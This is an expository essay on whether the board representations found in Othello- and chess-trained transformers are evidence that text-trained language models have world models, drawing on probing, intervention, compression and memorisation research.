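# Compact game rules and open-ended text: what game-trained networks show about world models in language models

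## What is the argument about games and text?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights to make that token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of human writing. The resulting systems can answer questions, write programs and solve logic puzzles, although the training task is only to predict the next token.

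Researchers disagree about what such a network has learned by the end of training. Some think it has learned a long list of correlations between tokens, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls "surface statistics". Others think that predicting text well enough requires a network to represent the people, objects and events that the text is about. In a 2022 survey, researchers in the field split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense (Melanie Mitchell, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, 2025).

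It is hard to test whether a language model has a world model, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that produced its training text. The state of a system is the set of facts about it that determine what can happen next. In a board game, those facts are few and easy to list. Researchers have therefore trained small networks, built like language models, only on lists of moves, and then looked inside them for a representation of the board. They found one, and many people took this as evidence about language models in general. The objection is that games may be an unusually favourable case, because they have a small, exact state and short rules, which human writing lacks.

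### A network trained on Othello moves

Most of the evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White starts with discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line (along a row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if Black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 lies between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White can then play D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between white discs on D3 and D5 and turns it white. The game ends when no legal moves remain, and the player with more discs wins.

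The written record of this opening is "E3, D3". It shows which squares the players have filled, but not what colour the discs are now. The disc on D4, for example, has changed colour although nobody played there. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can flip many times. The colours determine which moves are legal, and working them out from the record takes some computation. The state of an Othello game is the contents of every square plus whose turn it is.

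Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a network on the records. The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network represents each move as a list of 512 numbers, called activations. Each layer updates a move's list using the lists for earlier moves, then passes it to the next layer. The network uses the final activations to compute a score for each of the 60 possible next moves. The training data contained no picture of a board, no rules, and no indication that there were two players.

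After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorised games cannot account for this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed one of Black's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. When they tested that copy on the missing games, it erred 0.02% of the time. (A version trained on about 112,000 human championship games did worse, with 5.17% illegal moves, but it had far less data, and the players in those games were choosing good moves and not merely legal ones.)

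### Reading the board and changing it

Legal play alone doesn't show how the network chooses its moves, so Li and colleagues trained probes to find out. A probe is a small classifier that is trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can do some computation itself.

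A probe should be simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself. David Bau, who co-wrote the Othello paper, gives a different example in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. A large enough classifier could guess a user's gender from raw text, so its success would show little about the chatbot under study. Finding a single neuron in the chatbot that indicated the user's gender would be much better evidence.

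By this standard, the first results were mixed. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their error of about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against 26.2% on the untrained network. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell recalls that she was not impressed at the time. She thought the activations might hold only a compressed copy of the move list, which the nonlinear probe then turned into a board. The comparison with the untrained network weakens this worry, since the same kind of probe performed poorly there, but doesn't rule it out. Training could have put the move list into a form the probe could use more easily, without producing a board.

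The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda resolved most of the difficulty by changing what the probes were trained to detect. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), he labeled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", according to whether its disc belongs to the player about to move. The same network predicts the moves of both sides, and the rules are identical for both, so this is a simpler way to track the board. It also explains why the earlier linear probes failed. If a black disc on E5 never flips, it is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so the activation that marks ownership changes sign with every move. A linear probe for "black" applies the same weights on every turn and cannot follow the change. A nonlinear probe can combine whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear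 probes did this.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes were right about 75% of the time with the labels "black" and "white", and 99.6% of the time with the new labels "mine" and "yours". Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence, even more so after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

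Even a perfect linear probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the network is running and checking whether its output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe's output was a board that differed in one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is stronger evidence because the network cannot have learned correlations about positions that never occur.

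The procedure for these edits was complicated and could have disturbed the network in ways that are hard to trace. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a single addition to the activations at each layer, in the direction that the linear probe had identified as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

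Kenneth Li explains the logic with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). Two friends play Othello indoors, calling out their moves, while a crow sits outside the window where it cannot see the board. After many games the crow starts to call out legal moves. One day the host cleans the windowsill and finds two kinds of birdseed arranged in a grid like the position in the last game. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing. During the next game the guest rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which corresponds to the intervention.

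In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the result on other networks. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one small network, but all seven models were trained on the same game.

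### What counts as a world model

Researchers usually describe these results by saying that Othello-GPT has a "world model", a term with several meanings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experiments can test. Roughly, a network has a world model if it internally represents the state of whatever produced the data, a simple function can read out that representation, and the network uses it.

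The formal version has a few parts. There is a world W, and an observation function α that turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. The model M is a simplified description of the world. The activations contain M if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

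φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where φ₁ is the function that describes the world directly, and the small circles mean "applied after". For Othello, W is the game in progress, α produces the list of moves, g is the probe and M is the board. The equation then requires that probing the activations give the same answer as looking at the board. Both g and φ₁ have to be simple, since otherwise almost any network would qualify.

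Three further conditions rule out trivial cases:

- **Learned.** No equally simple function recovers M from the input alone. Othello's colours pass, because they depend on combinations of moves. Whether a square is occupied does not pass, since a weighted sum over the move list already gives the answer, as Li and colleagues noted in the original study.
- **Emergent.** No equally simple function recovers M from the output. If developers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, it is no surprise to find that label in its activations.
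- **Causal.** The network's output depends on M, which is what interventions test.

A causal world model is complete if it alone determines the network's output, and partial if it determines only some aspect of that output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the partial case with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative continuations, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones, but the neuron could not determine the next letter. They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside a system like ChatGPT. They also allow a world model to be local, operating only on some subset of inputs, and speculate that local world models may be the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems.

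The definition is deliberately modest and does not require a network to simulate what would happen after an action. Good predictions are not enough to meet it, though, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences without modelling the game. In Mitchell's usage, a world model should also be abstract, or compressed, and efficient to use. She borrows a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. The kind of model Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define is closest to the map, so Othello-GPT can have a world model in their sense and still fall short of Mitchell's.

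### From Othello to language models

According to Mitchell, the first Othello paper impressed prominent researchers, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, called the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and added that he had little doubt the same holds for models trained on human text. He also based this view on behaviour in language models that he finds hard to explain otherwise, such as following instructions in other languages after learning to do so in English.

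The researchers who ran the experiments were more cautious. Li and colleagues left natural language for future work and suggested starting with language models whose training text includes game records. Nanda wrote that his result slightly strengthens the evidence that networks trained on next-token prediction can learn a model of the world. One good example is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't show whether training on text actually produces such models, or how often.

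The objection concerns this gap. It needs two more terms. A heuristic is a local rule that is often but not always right and covers only some cases, and a bag of heuristics is a large number of them whose outputs are added together, with no single short procedure behind them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A game such as Othello has a small, exact state and short rules.
2. A network that predicts game moves therefore gains accuracy by learning the state and the rules.
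3. Open-ended text, meaning human writing on any subject, has neither. Nobody can list the full state of the world and of the authors behind it, and no short set of rules fixes which word may come next.
4. A network that predicts text may therefore do better with a bag of heuristics than with an exact model.
5. So a world model in a game-trained network is not direct evidence of one in a text-trained network.

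This argument is a reconstruction, and not everyone whose claims it uses endorses all of it. The first and third premises and the conclusion draw most on Nanda. He called any generalisation from Othello-GPT to language models speculative and gave four reasons. Othello is a far simpler environment than language or the real world. Its state space, the set of positions that can arise, is far smaller. Othello-GPT is probably over-parametrised, meaning it has more weights than the task needs, whereas language models are always under-parametrised, with too few weights to capture everything that would help them predict. Finally, Othello has a ground-truth solution for the network to find. Nanda still thought that extrapolating from the game was better than nothing, but warned that it is easy to be overconfident.

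The nearest source for the second premise is Li's essay in The Gradient, where he observes that the board is a "sufficient statistic" for predicting the next move. Once the board and the player to move are fixed, the rest of the game record adds nothing about which moves are legal. Li contrasts this with real language models, for which researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text. His contrast is about what researchers know, so it does not show that text lacks a state worth learning. The third premise needs some such claim if the fourth is to follow from it.

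The idea that language models may rely on heuristics comes from Mitchell, who argued for it differently. In 2024 a group of student researchers reported that Othello-GPT itself computes its board from many rules that each cover a small part of it. Mitchell compared this to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without offering a compact account of their motion. She expects such a collection of rules to be of little use in new situations, such as a ten-by-ten board. She noted that language models still fail in unexpected places, and suggested that this might be because they also rely on heuristics, on a much larger scale. In February 2025, she concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing.

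Mitchell's reasoning fits the numbered argument less well than it first appears to. If networks learn heuristics even in Othello, a small state and short rules do not guarantee that a network will learn a short procedure. The second premise would have to be weaker, because prediction may reward getting the board right without rewarding a compact way of computing it. Her remarks about people also count against the fourth premise. She guesses that humans form abstract models partly because their surroundings are complex and keep changing, and partly because they have limited memory and energy. If so, an open-ended world could lead a learner to form abstract models, at least if it cannot store enough special cases.

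A network can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine the two, and they let their equations hold approximately because neural networks rarely do anything perfectly. Their example is Othello-GPT, which has an internal representation of the board but relies on brittle heuristics for some of its predictions, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. A language model could likewise use a world model for some subjects and loose rules for others, so finding heuristics in it would not settle whether it also has a world model.

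## Why would predicting game moves reward an exact, compact state?

The argument's second premise is that a network predicting game moves becomes more accurate by learning the game's state and rules. Part of this follows from a theorem about machines with finitely many states, but the strength of the incentive depends on how heavily training penalizes a wrong prediction and on which moves the network has to predict.

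### A game as an automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton. An automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of symbols. A transition function δ takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state. In Othello, a state is the board position and whose turn it is, the symbols are the 60 playable squares, and δ places a disc and flips the discs it traps. Vafa and colleagues add a "reject" state that every illegal move leads to and no move can leave, so a sequence of moves is valid if it never reaches that state.

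Different lists of moves can lead to the same state. Suppose Black opens with E3, White replies F3, and Black plays F4. If Black makes the same two moves in the opposite order, the list is F4, F3, E3. Both games now have black discs on D4, E3, E4, E5 and F4, white discs on D5 and F3, and White to move. White's only legal moves are D3 and F5. The two games will also allow the same moves from then on, because δ depends only on the current state and the next move.

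The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives the converse. Call two move lists s₁ and s₂ equivalent if every continuation x is legal after both of them or after neither. The theorem says that the smallest automaton for the game has exactly one state for each group of equivalent lists. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore legal from one but not the other, although the difference may appear only several moves later. Researchers have used this fact to test trained networks. The smallest automaton merges some boards that a player would tell apart. For example, all finished games share one state, whoever won, because no move can follow any of them.

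Vafa and colleagues use automata to define what it would mean for a network to learn a game. A network recovers the automaton if, after any legal list of moves, it gives positive probability to all the legal continuations, of any length, and to no others. It satisfies exact next-token prediction if the same holds for single moves:

m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) ≠ q_reject

Here s is the list of moves so far, q is the state it leads to, and m(a | s) is the probability the network gives to a as the next move. Their Proposition 2.3 is that these two conditions are equivalent. One direction is immediate, since a single move is a short continuation. For the other, a longer continuation is legal only if each move is legal when played. An exact predictor gives positive probability to every move of a legal continuation and zero to the first illegal move of any other, so it generates exactly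 the legal continuations.

Real networks never output a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1%. Othello-GPT gives legal moves much higher probabilities than illegal ones. In the games Nanda examined, the log probability was around −2 (roughly 14%) for legal moves and around −11 (roughly 0.002%) for illegal ones.

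The proposition constrains only outputs, so an enormous table of legal move lists would also satisfy it. An exact predictor must produce the same outputs as one that tracks the state, but the proof does not require it to store the state.

### What a wrong prediction costs

During training, the network's loss on each move is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the move that came next. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a position has 10 legal moves and each is equally likely, as in Othello-GPT's training games. Because the choice among them is random, the lowest average loss a network can achieve is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, by giving each move a probability of 10%.

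Now suppose the network mistakes one illegal move for a legal one and spreads its probability evenly over eleven moves. Its loss rises to ln 11 = 2.398, an extra cost of about 0.095 nats. Overlooking a legal move can cost more. If the network gives one legal move a probability of only 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its average loss is

0.1 × 6.908 + 0.9 × 2.198 = 2.669

which is about 0.37 nats above the minimum. The neglected move comes up one time in ten, and the loss is then very large. A network therefore cannot score well by finding one safe move in each position. It has to find all of them.

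The same arithmetic gives a rough value for knowing the colours of the discs. In a position with 30 empty squares, 10 of them legal, a network that knows only which squares are occupied might spread its probability evenly over all 30. Its loss would then be ln 30 = 3.401 nats, about 1.1 more than the minimum, so tracking colours can reduce the loss a lot. Correcting the last few errors reduces it much less. Wrongly adding one illegal move in one position out of a hundred raises the average loss by only about 0.001 nats a move, so a network with very good heuristics would gain little by replacing them with an exact rule.

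### Short programs and long tables

This incentive applies to any method that finds the legal moves, whether it is long or short. The usual argument for short methods is the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice first sends Bob a model h, then sends the data in a code based on that model's predictions. The total length of this two-part code is

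L = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h)

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the model. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the distribution α, which gives some models shorter codes than others. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data Y given the inputs X and the model, and it is small when the model predicts Y well.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the records of 20 million Othello games, each 60 moves long, with 10 equally likely legal moves at every turn. Without a model, naming one of 60 squares takes 5.9 bits, and the whole set takes about 7.1 billion bits. A compact program that works out the legal moves might be 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits. Once Bob has it, each move takes only 3.3 bits, and the total falls to about 4.0 billion. After about 50 games, the program has saved more than the 8,000 bits needed to send it.

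Alice could instead send a table of the 20 million games and then point to its entries. The table would take 7.1 billion bits, so she would save nothing, and it would not help Bob with a new game. A table of every possible game would be far too large, because even with five choices a turn, there would be about 95 trillion ways to play the first 20 moves.

Although the program comes out far ahead in this comparison, a trained network won't necessarily contain something like it. Ordinary next-token training minimises only the second term of the formula and doesn't penalise the length of the network's method. Shaw and colleagues also tested a loss that does include this penalty. For one algorithmic task, they built a simple solution by hand in a transformer, and it scored better on their combined objective than less compressible solutions did. But standard training methods failed to find such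 a solution when they started from random weights.

Length also depends on the encoding. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that writing a network's weights in bits requires rounding them, and that the chosen precision changes the balance between the two terms. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a network's architecture acts as an implicit version of α, giving some functions short encodings and others long ones. A one-line loop may be harder to express in a transformer's weights than a function that takes a programmer many lines.

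Finally, the penalty for a model's length matters less as the data grow. Peter Grünwald notes in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that, with enough data, a two-part code comes to resemble whichever available model compresses the data best. A million-bit bag of heuristics would add only 0.025% to Alice's 4.0 billion bits. Even Othello-GPT's 25 million weights, at 16 bits each, would take 400 million bits, far less than the 3.1 billion that good predictions save. If two models predict equally well, the shorter one is still better under the principle, but only by a tiny margin in a dataset of this size.

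### Three meanings of "compact"

"Compact" can describe the length of the rule, the size of the state, or the amount of computation needed to find that state.

Othello has a small state as well as a short rule. Each of the four central squares is black or white, each of the other 60 is black, white or empty, and one more bit records whose turn it is, so about 100 bits are enough. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A driver's current intersection and destination take only about 24 bits to record, but no short rule generates the map, so a program for finding legal turns has to list the streets one by one.

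The computation is harder to keep small in Othello. A short program would start with the opening board and update it after every move, so late in the game it would have made more than 50 updates in order. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT has only about five layers to work out the board, and has to do so for every point in the game at once. Vafa and colleagues cite a proof that transformers with few layers can, in theory, represent any finite automaton, so an exact answer may still be possible. But the network has to compute it differently from the short program, and its method may take much longer to describe.

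Storing the board also takes up a lot of space in the network's activations. Nanda's probes use two directions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions. He calls this "a major investment" and thinks it makes sense because the network has no other task that could use the space. He expects that many crude heuristics would take up less space and work tolerably, but perform much worse.

A transformer also doesn't have to keep a complete summary of the game in any one place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) calls a summary of the past a "belief state" if it is as useful for predicting the whole future as the full past is. Older recurrent networks have to build something like this, because they pass only a fixed-size summary from one step to the next. A transformer can look back at every earlier token. *The Belief State Transformer*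 (2024) proves that a next-token predictor's final activations need not form a belief state. In Othello, those activations only have to indicate the next legal moves, and after another move the network can work out the board again from the full list of moves.

The original probe results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong after the seventh layer but 4.6% after the eighth and last, possibly because the network had dropped some information about the board after using it. Teoh and colleagues try to produce belief states by adding a second training task to next-token prediction: the network must learn activations that, together with the next token, can be used to predict its next activations. They prove that a network that does both tasks perfectly has a belief state. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee one, so researchers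 had to find the board inside Othello-GPT by experiment and could not have deduced it from the network's accuracy.

### When the board hardly matters

Proposition 2.3 requires exact predictions, and Vafa and colleagues use a made-up game to show how much this requirement matters. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs. Play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

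Suppose a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one-seventh. With n = 1,000, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so no column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. The model's predictions are perfect in all of those states. When one column is full, its loss is ln(7/6), or about 0.15 nats, higher than that of a perfect prediction. Averaged over all states, complete knowledge of the board would reduce the loss by only about 0.001 nats a move.

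This game has an even shorter rule than Othello and a smaller state, at about 70 bits, yet a network would gain almost nothing by learning that state. A short rule and a small state are not enough, because the incentive to learn the state depends on how often it changes what can happen next. In Othello, the colours of the discs affect the legal moves at almost every turn, which makes the game unusually favourable for finding a world model.

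### Legal moves and good moves

The choice of training games also matters. To best predict random games like those used to train Othello-GPT, a network has to identify every legal move in every position, including pointless ones. Almost any disc on the board can affect which moves are legal.

Games between strong players provide a different target. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) explain in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-token training on such games does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. Strong players rarely make either, so the network can give both a low probability with little effect on its training loss. It may still need to know a lot about the board, since a strong player's choice depends on much more about the position than which moves are legal. But it needs this knowledge only for positions that strong players reach,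 and only where it affects their choice.

A commenter under Nanda's post took this idea to its limit by imagining a version of Othello in which the first player can press a button marked "win". A perfect agent trained to win would press it at once, without needing to learn anything about the board. The commenter also mentioned chess endgame databases, which give perfect moves by look-up and contain no recognisable model of chess. Another commenter replied that real training stops well short of perfection, and that different networks can produce the same optimal play, some with a world model and some with heuristics. On this view, the useful question is which kind of network training tends to find. The first commenter agreed that, outside simple problems, most agents would probably keep traces of their world models. The thought experiment also concerns agents that maximise a reward, whereas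 a network that predicts recorded games has to match the players' moves, including their mistakes.

Nanda noted that the version of Othello-GPT trained on good play "seems to have a much worse world model". Li and colleagues' probe results support this. At the best layer, nonlinear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong in the network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7% in the one trained on random games. But the championship network also had far less training data, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to good play.

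Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments come closer to a fair comparison. They trained networks of 86 million weights on random games and on games between people or chess programs, then tried to force each network into an illegal move. The simplest opponent, which played random legal moves, succeeded in 67.3% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in only 10.7% against one trained on 16 million human games. When the test began from unfamiliar positions, reached by 60 random moves, the opponent's success rate against the second network rose to 49.5%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this network had seemed reliable mainly because its own moves kept returning the game to familiar positions. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the board from move lists, includes a set of random legal games to test for this kind of weakness.

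Even so, 49.5% is lower than 67.3%, so the experiment does not show that random games teach the rules of chess better. The result was similar with 500,000 games of each kind. The opponent succeeded in 95.4% of games against the network trained on random play and 82.3% against the one trained on high-quality games. Those figures come from different starting positions, because Balogh and Jelasity took the openings from each network's own training games. Random play does reward a network more for representing the whole board, but in chess this was not enough to make the network follow the rules reliably.

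## Why might predicting open-ended text reward many partial rules?

Nothing matters as much for predicting ordinary text as the board does for predicting Othello moves. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Maria put the kettle on and went to find her brother." What comes next depends on how long kettles take to boil, how Maria gets on with her brother, and whether the story is a comedy or a ghost story. Each of these changes the probabilities a little, and a network can improve its predictions somewhat by learning loose associations, such as the one between kettles and tea.

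Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* states a common view that today's models appear to learn "scores of disconnected rules of thumb" that work in specific scenarios but don't form a consistent whole. Text differs from game records in several ways that could lead models to learn such rules.

### A state that nobody can list

Different sequences of Othello moves can lead to the same position, but text rarely works this way. A later sentence can quote any earlier one, so two passages that differ by a single word also differ in what may follow. An exact state for a half-finished novel would have to include the whole text so far and any facts about the author and the world that affect the rest. A state of manageable size must therefore be approximate, keeping only the distinctions that affect later text often enough to matter.

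Text can still have a state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) study sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each step. They note that such a machine can represent any dataset of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states and statistics that change over time. The argument's third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that text has a state but nobody can write down a finite list of the possible states.

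Board games share part of this problem. An exact representation of the kind Shai and colleagues study uses roughly one dimension per possible state, and they expect both language and board games to need more dimensions than a network has. Othello-GPT avoids needing so many by representing each square separately, and the same 64 squares are enough for every position. A language model could likewise track Maria's location, her mood and the kettle separately. But a story can introduce new people and objects at any point, so no fixed list of things to track is enough for every story.

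### Working from fragments

The moves in an Othello game determine the whole board, but a passage of text leaves most of the situation it describes uncertain. The best a predictor can do is assign each possible situation a probability and revise those probabilities as it reads. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state, in the sense defined earlier.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A predictor that starts at an unknown point gives each step a probability of one-third. After a 0 followed by a 1, the next token must be the random bit, because no other starting point allows that order. After a 1 followed by a 0, the 0 could be the random bit, in which case another 0 comes next, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 comes next. The predictor should give 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next token in both cases, but its probabilities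 for later tokens should differ between them.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If b(i) is the current probability of hidden state i, then after token x the new probability of state j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · Pr(x, j | i) / Pr(x)

where Pr(x, j | i) is the chance that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to j, and Pr(x) is the total probability that the predictor gave to x.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines and looked for belief states inside them. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear map from the network's 64 activations recovered it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map put every point at the centre of the triangle. Another machine had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances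 between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from every layer.

Incomplete information therefore does not favour heuristics by itself. An ideal predictor that cannot see the source's state must infer that state as well as learn how the source behaves. But these machines were small, with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks used the representation, so the result does not meet the causal condition in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model. For language, Shai and colleagues expect that a network could hold belief states only in compressed form, and they leave open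 which information it would keep.

### Facts that no rule generates

The rules of Othello apply to every position, including those a network has never seen, but much of what a network needs to predict text carries over poorly to new cases. Knowing where a thousand poets were born, for example, is little help in working out where the next one was. A few such facts come up constantly, while a huge number come up rarely but together make up a substantial share of the text.

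Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a learner in this position has to memorise. In his model, examples come from many small groups, such as species of bird, and the learner doesn't know in advance how common each group is. A learner memorises an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on that example but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Suppose a group appears exactly once among n training examples. It may be an outlier that will never appear again, or it may make up about 1/n of all the data and be likely to reappear. One example is not enough to tell which. Ignoring the example does no harm in the first case but adds errors in the second. Because a long tail contains many groups with a frequency of about 1/n, the learner does best by memorising every such example, including the outliers.

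Feldman gives a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common item's frequency is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear only once. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's. With ten classes, the best possible learner's error rate is about 15%.

The theorem concerns classification and assumes labels that the learner cannot work out from other examples. It therefore shows that a network has to memorise what it cannot predict from rules, but not that text lacks rules. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) study a task closer to language modelling, in which the learner predicts the next symbol. They prove that any nearly optimal learner must store almost all the information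 in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details, because it cannot tell which details matter. They assume that the groups in the data are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. For some of their tasks, a far smaller model would do almost as well, but a learner needs much more data to find it, so memorisation is necessary there because data is scarce.

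*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first empirical test of Feldman's theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites work on both images and language as support for the theory, but finds it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

### Authors as well as events

A language model has to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Writers make mistakes, tell lies and invent worlds. If some of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a network that always expects "Canberra" will predict their writing badly. A network can do better by using clues about who is writing. In the framework of Shai and colleagues, different users of language are separate components of the source, so the network has to infer both which user wrote the text and that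 user's current state.

The essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues that this leaves language models with fragments of many models of the world. On this account, a language model switches between characters, such as a physics student and a novelist, and each character has its own implicit picture of the world. In one example, the answer to a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, an enchanted ball in the Harry Potter books, mixes real mechanics with invented facts. The essay suggests that the model probably has no clear boundary between the two. A commenter objected that GPT-3.5's answer had placed bludgers "in the Harry Potter universe".

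Having to model authors doesn't settle the question in favour of heuristics either, because a network could keep one model of the world and add small corrections for people who get it wrong or choose to depart from it. Authors who disagree about Australia's capital agree about most other things, and even fantasy novels borrow much of their physics and psychology from real life.

### What a sub-model is worth

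Since a network cannot model everything exactly, it has to divide a limited number of parameters among many partial models. The capacity argument says that a sub-model is worth learning if

f × b > λ × c

where f is the fraction of tokens on which the sub-model helps, b is the number of bits it saves each time, c is the number of parameters it takes up, and λ is the number of bits per token that one parameter would save elsewhere.

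Suppose, to use invented numbers, that chess notation makes up 1 token in 100,000 and that tracking the board saves 1 bit on each of those tokens, for an average of 0.00001 bits per token of text. A phrase pattern, such as the tendency of "the" to follow "of", might help on 1 token in 100 and save only 0.05 bits each time, for an average of 0.0005. If both take the same number of parameters, the phrase pattern saves fifty times as much per parameter. If tracking the board takes ten times as many, the ratio rises to five hundred.

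Othello-GPT has only one task, so it "can afford a very expensive world model", as Nanda put it in the discussion under his Othello post. In the same discussion, a commenter complained that language models suggest illegal chess moves once a game reaches unfamiliar positions. The reply was that GPT-4 would naturally be bad at chess, since learning it would barely reduce the model's loss.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar rule for the features that a network represents. At the lowest possible loss, the network gives each feature capacity until a little more would reduce the loss by only a set amount, which is the same for all features. Features for which extra capacity would never reduce the loss by that much get none.

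Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They compare a network to someone packing a knapsack, who chooses the items with the most value for their weight. They prove that an ideal learner with limited capacity learns none of a rare body of facts if its capacity is below one threshold, and all of it if its capacity is above a second, higher threshold.

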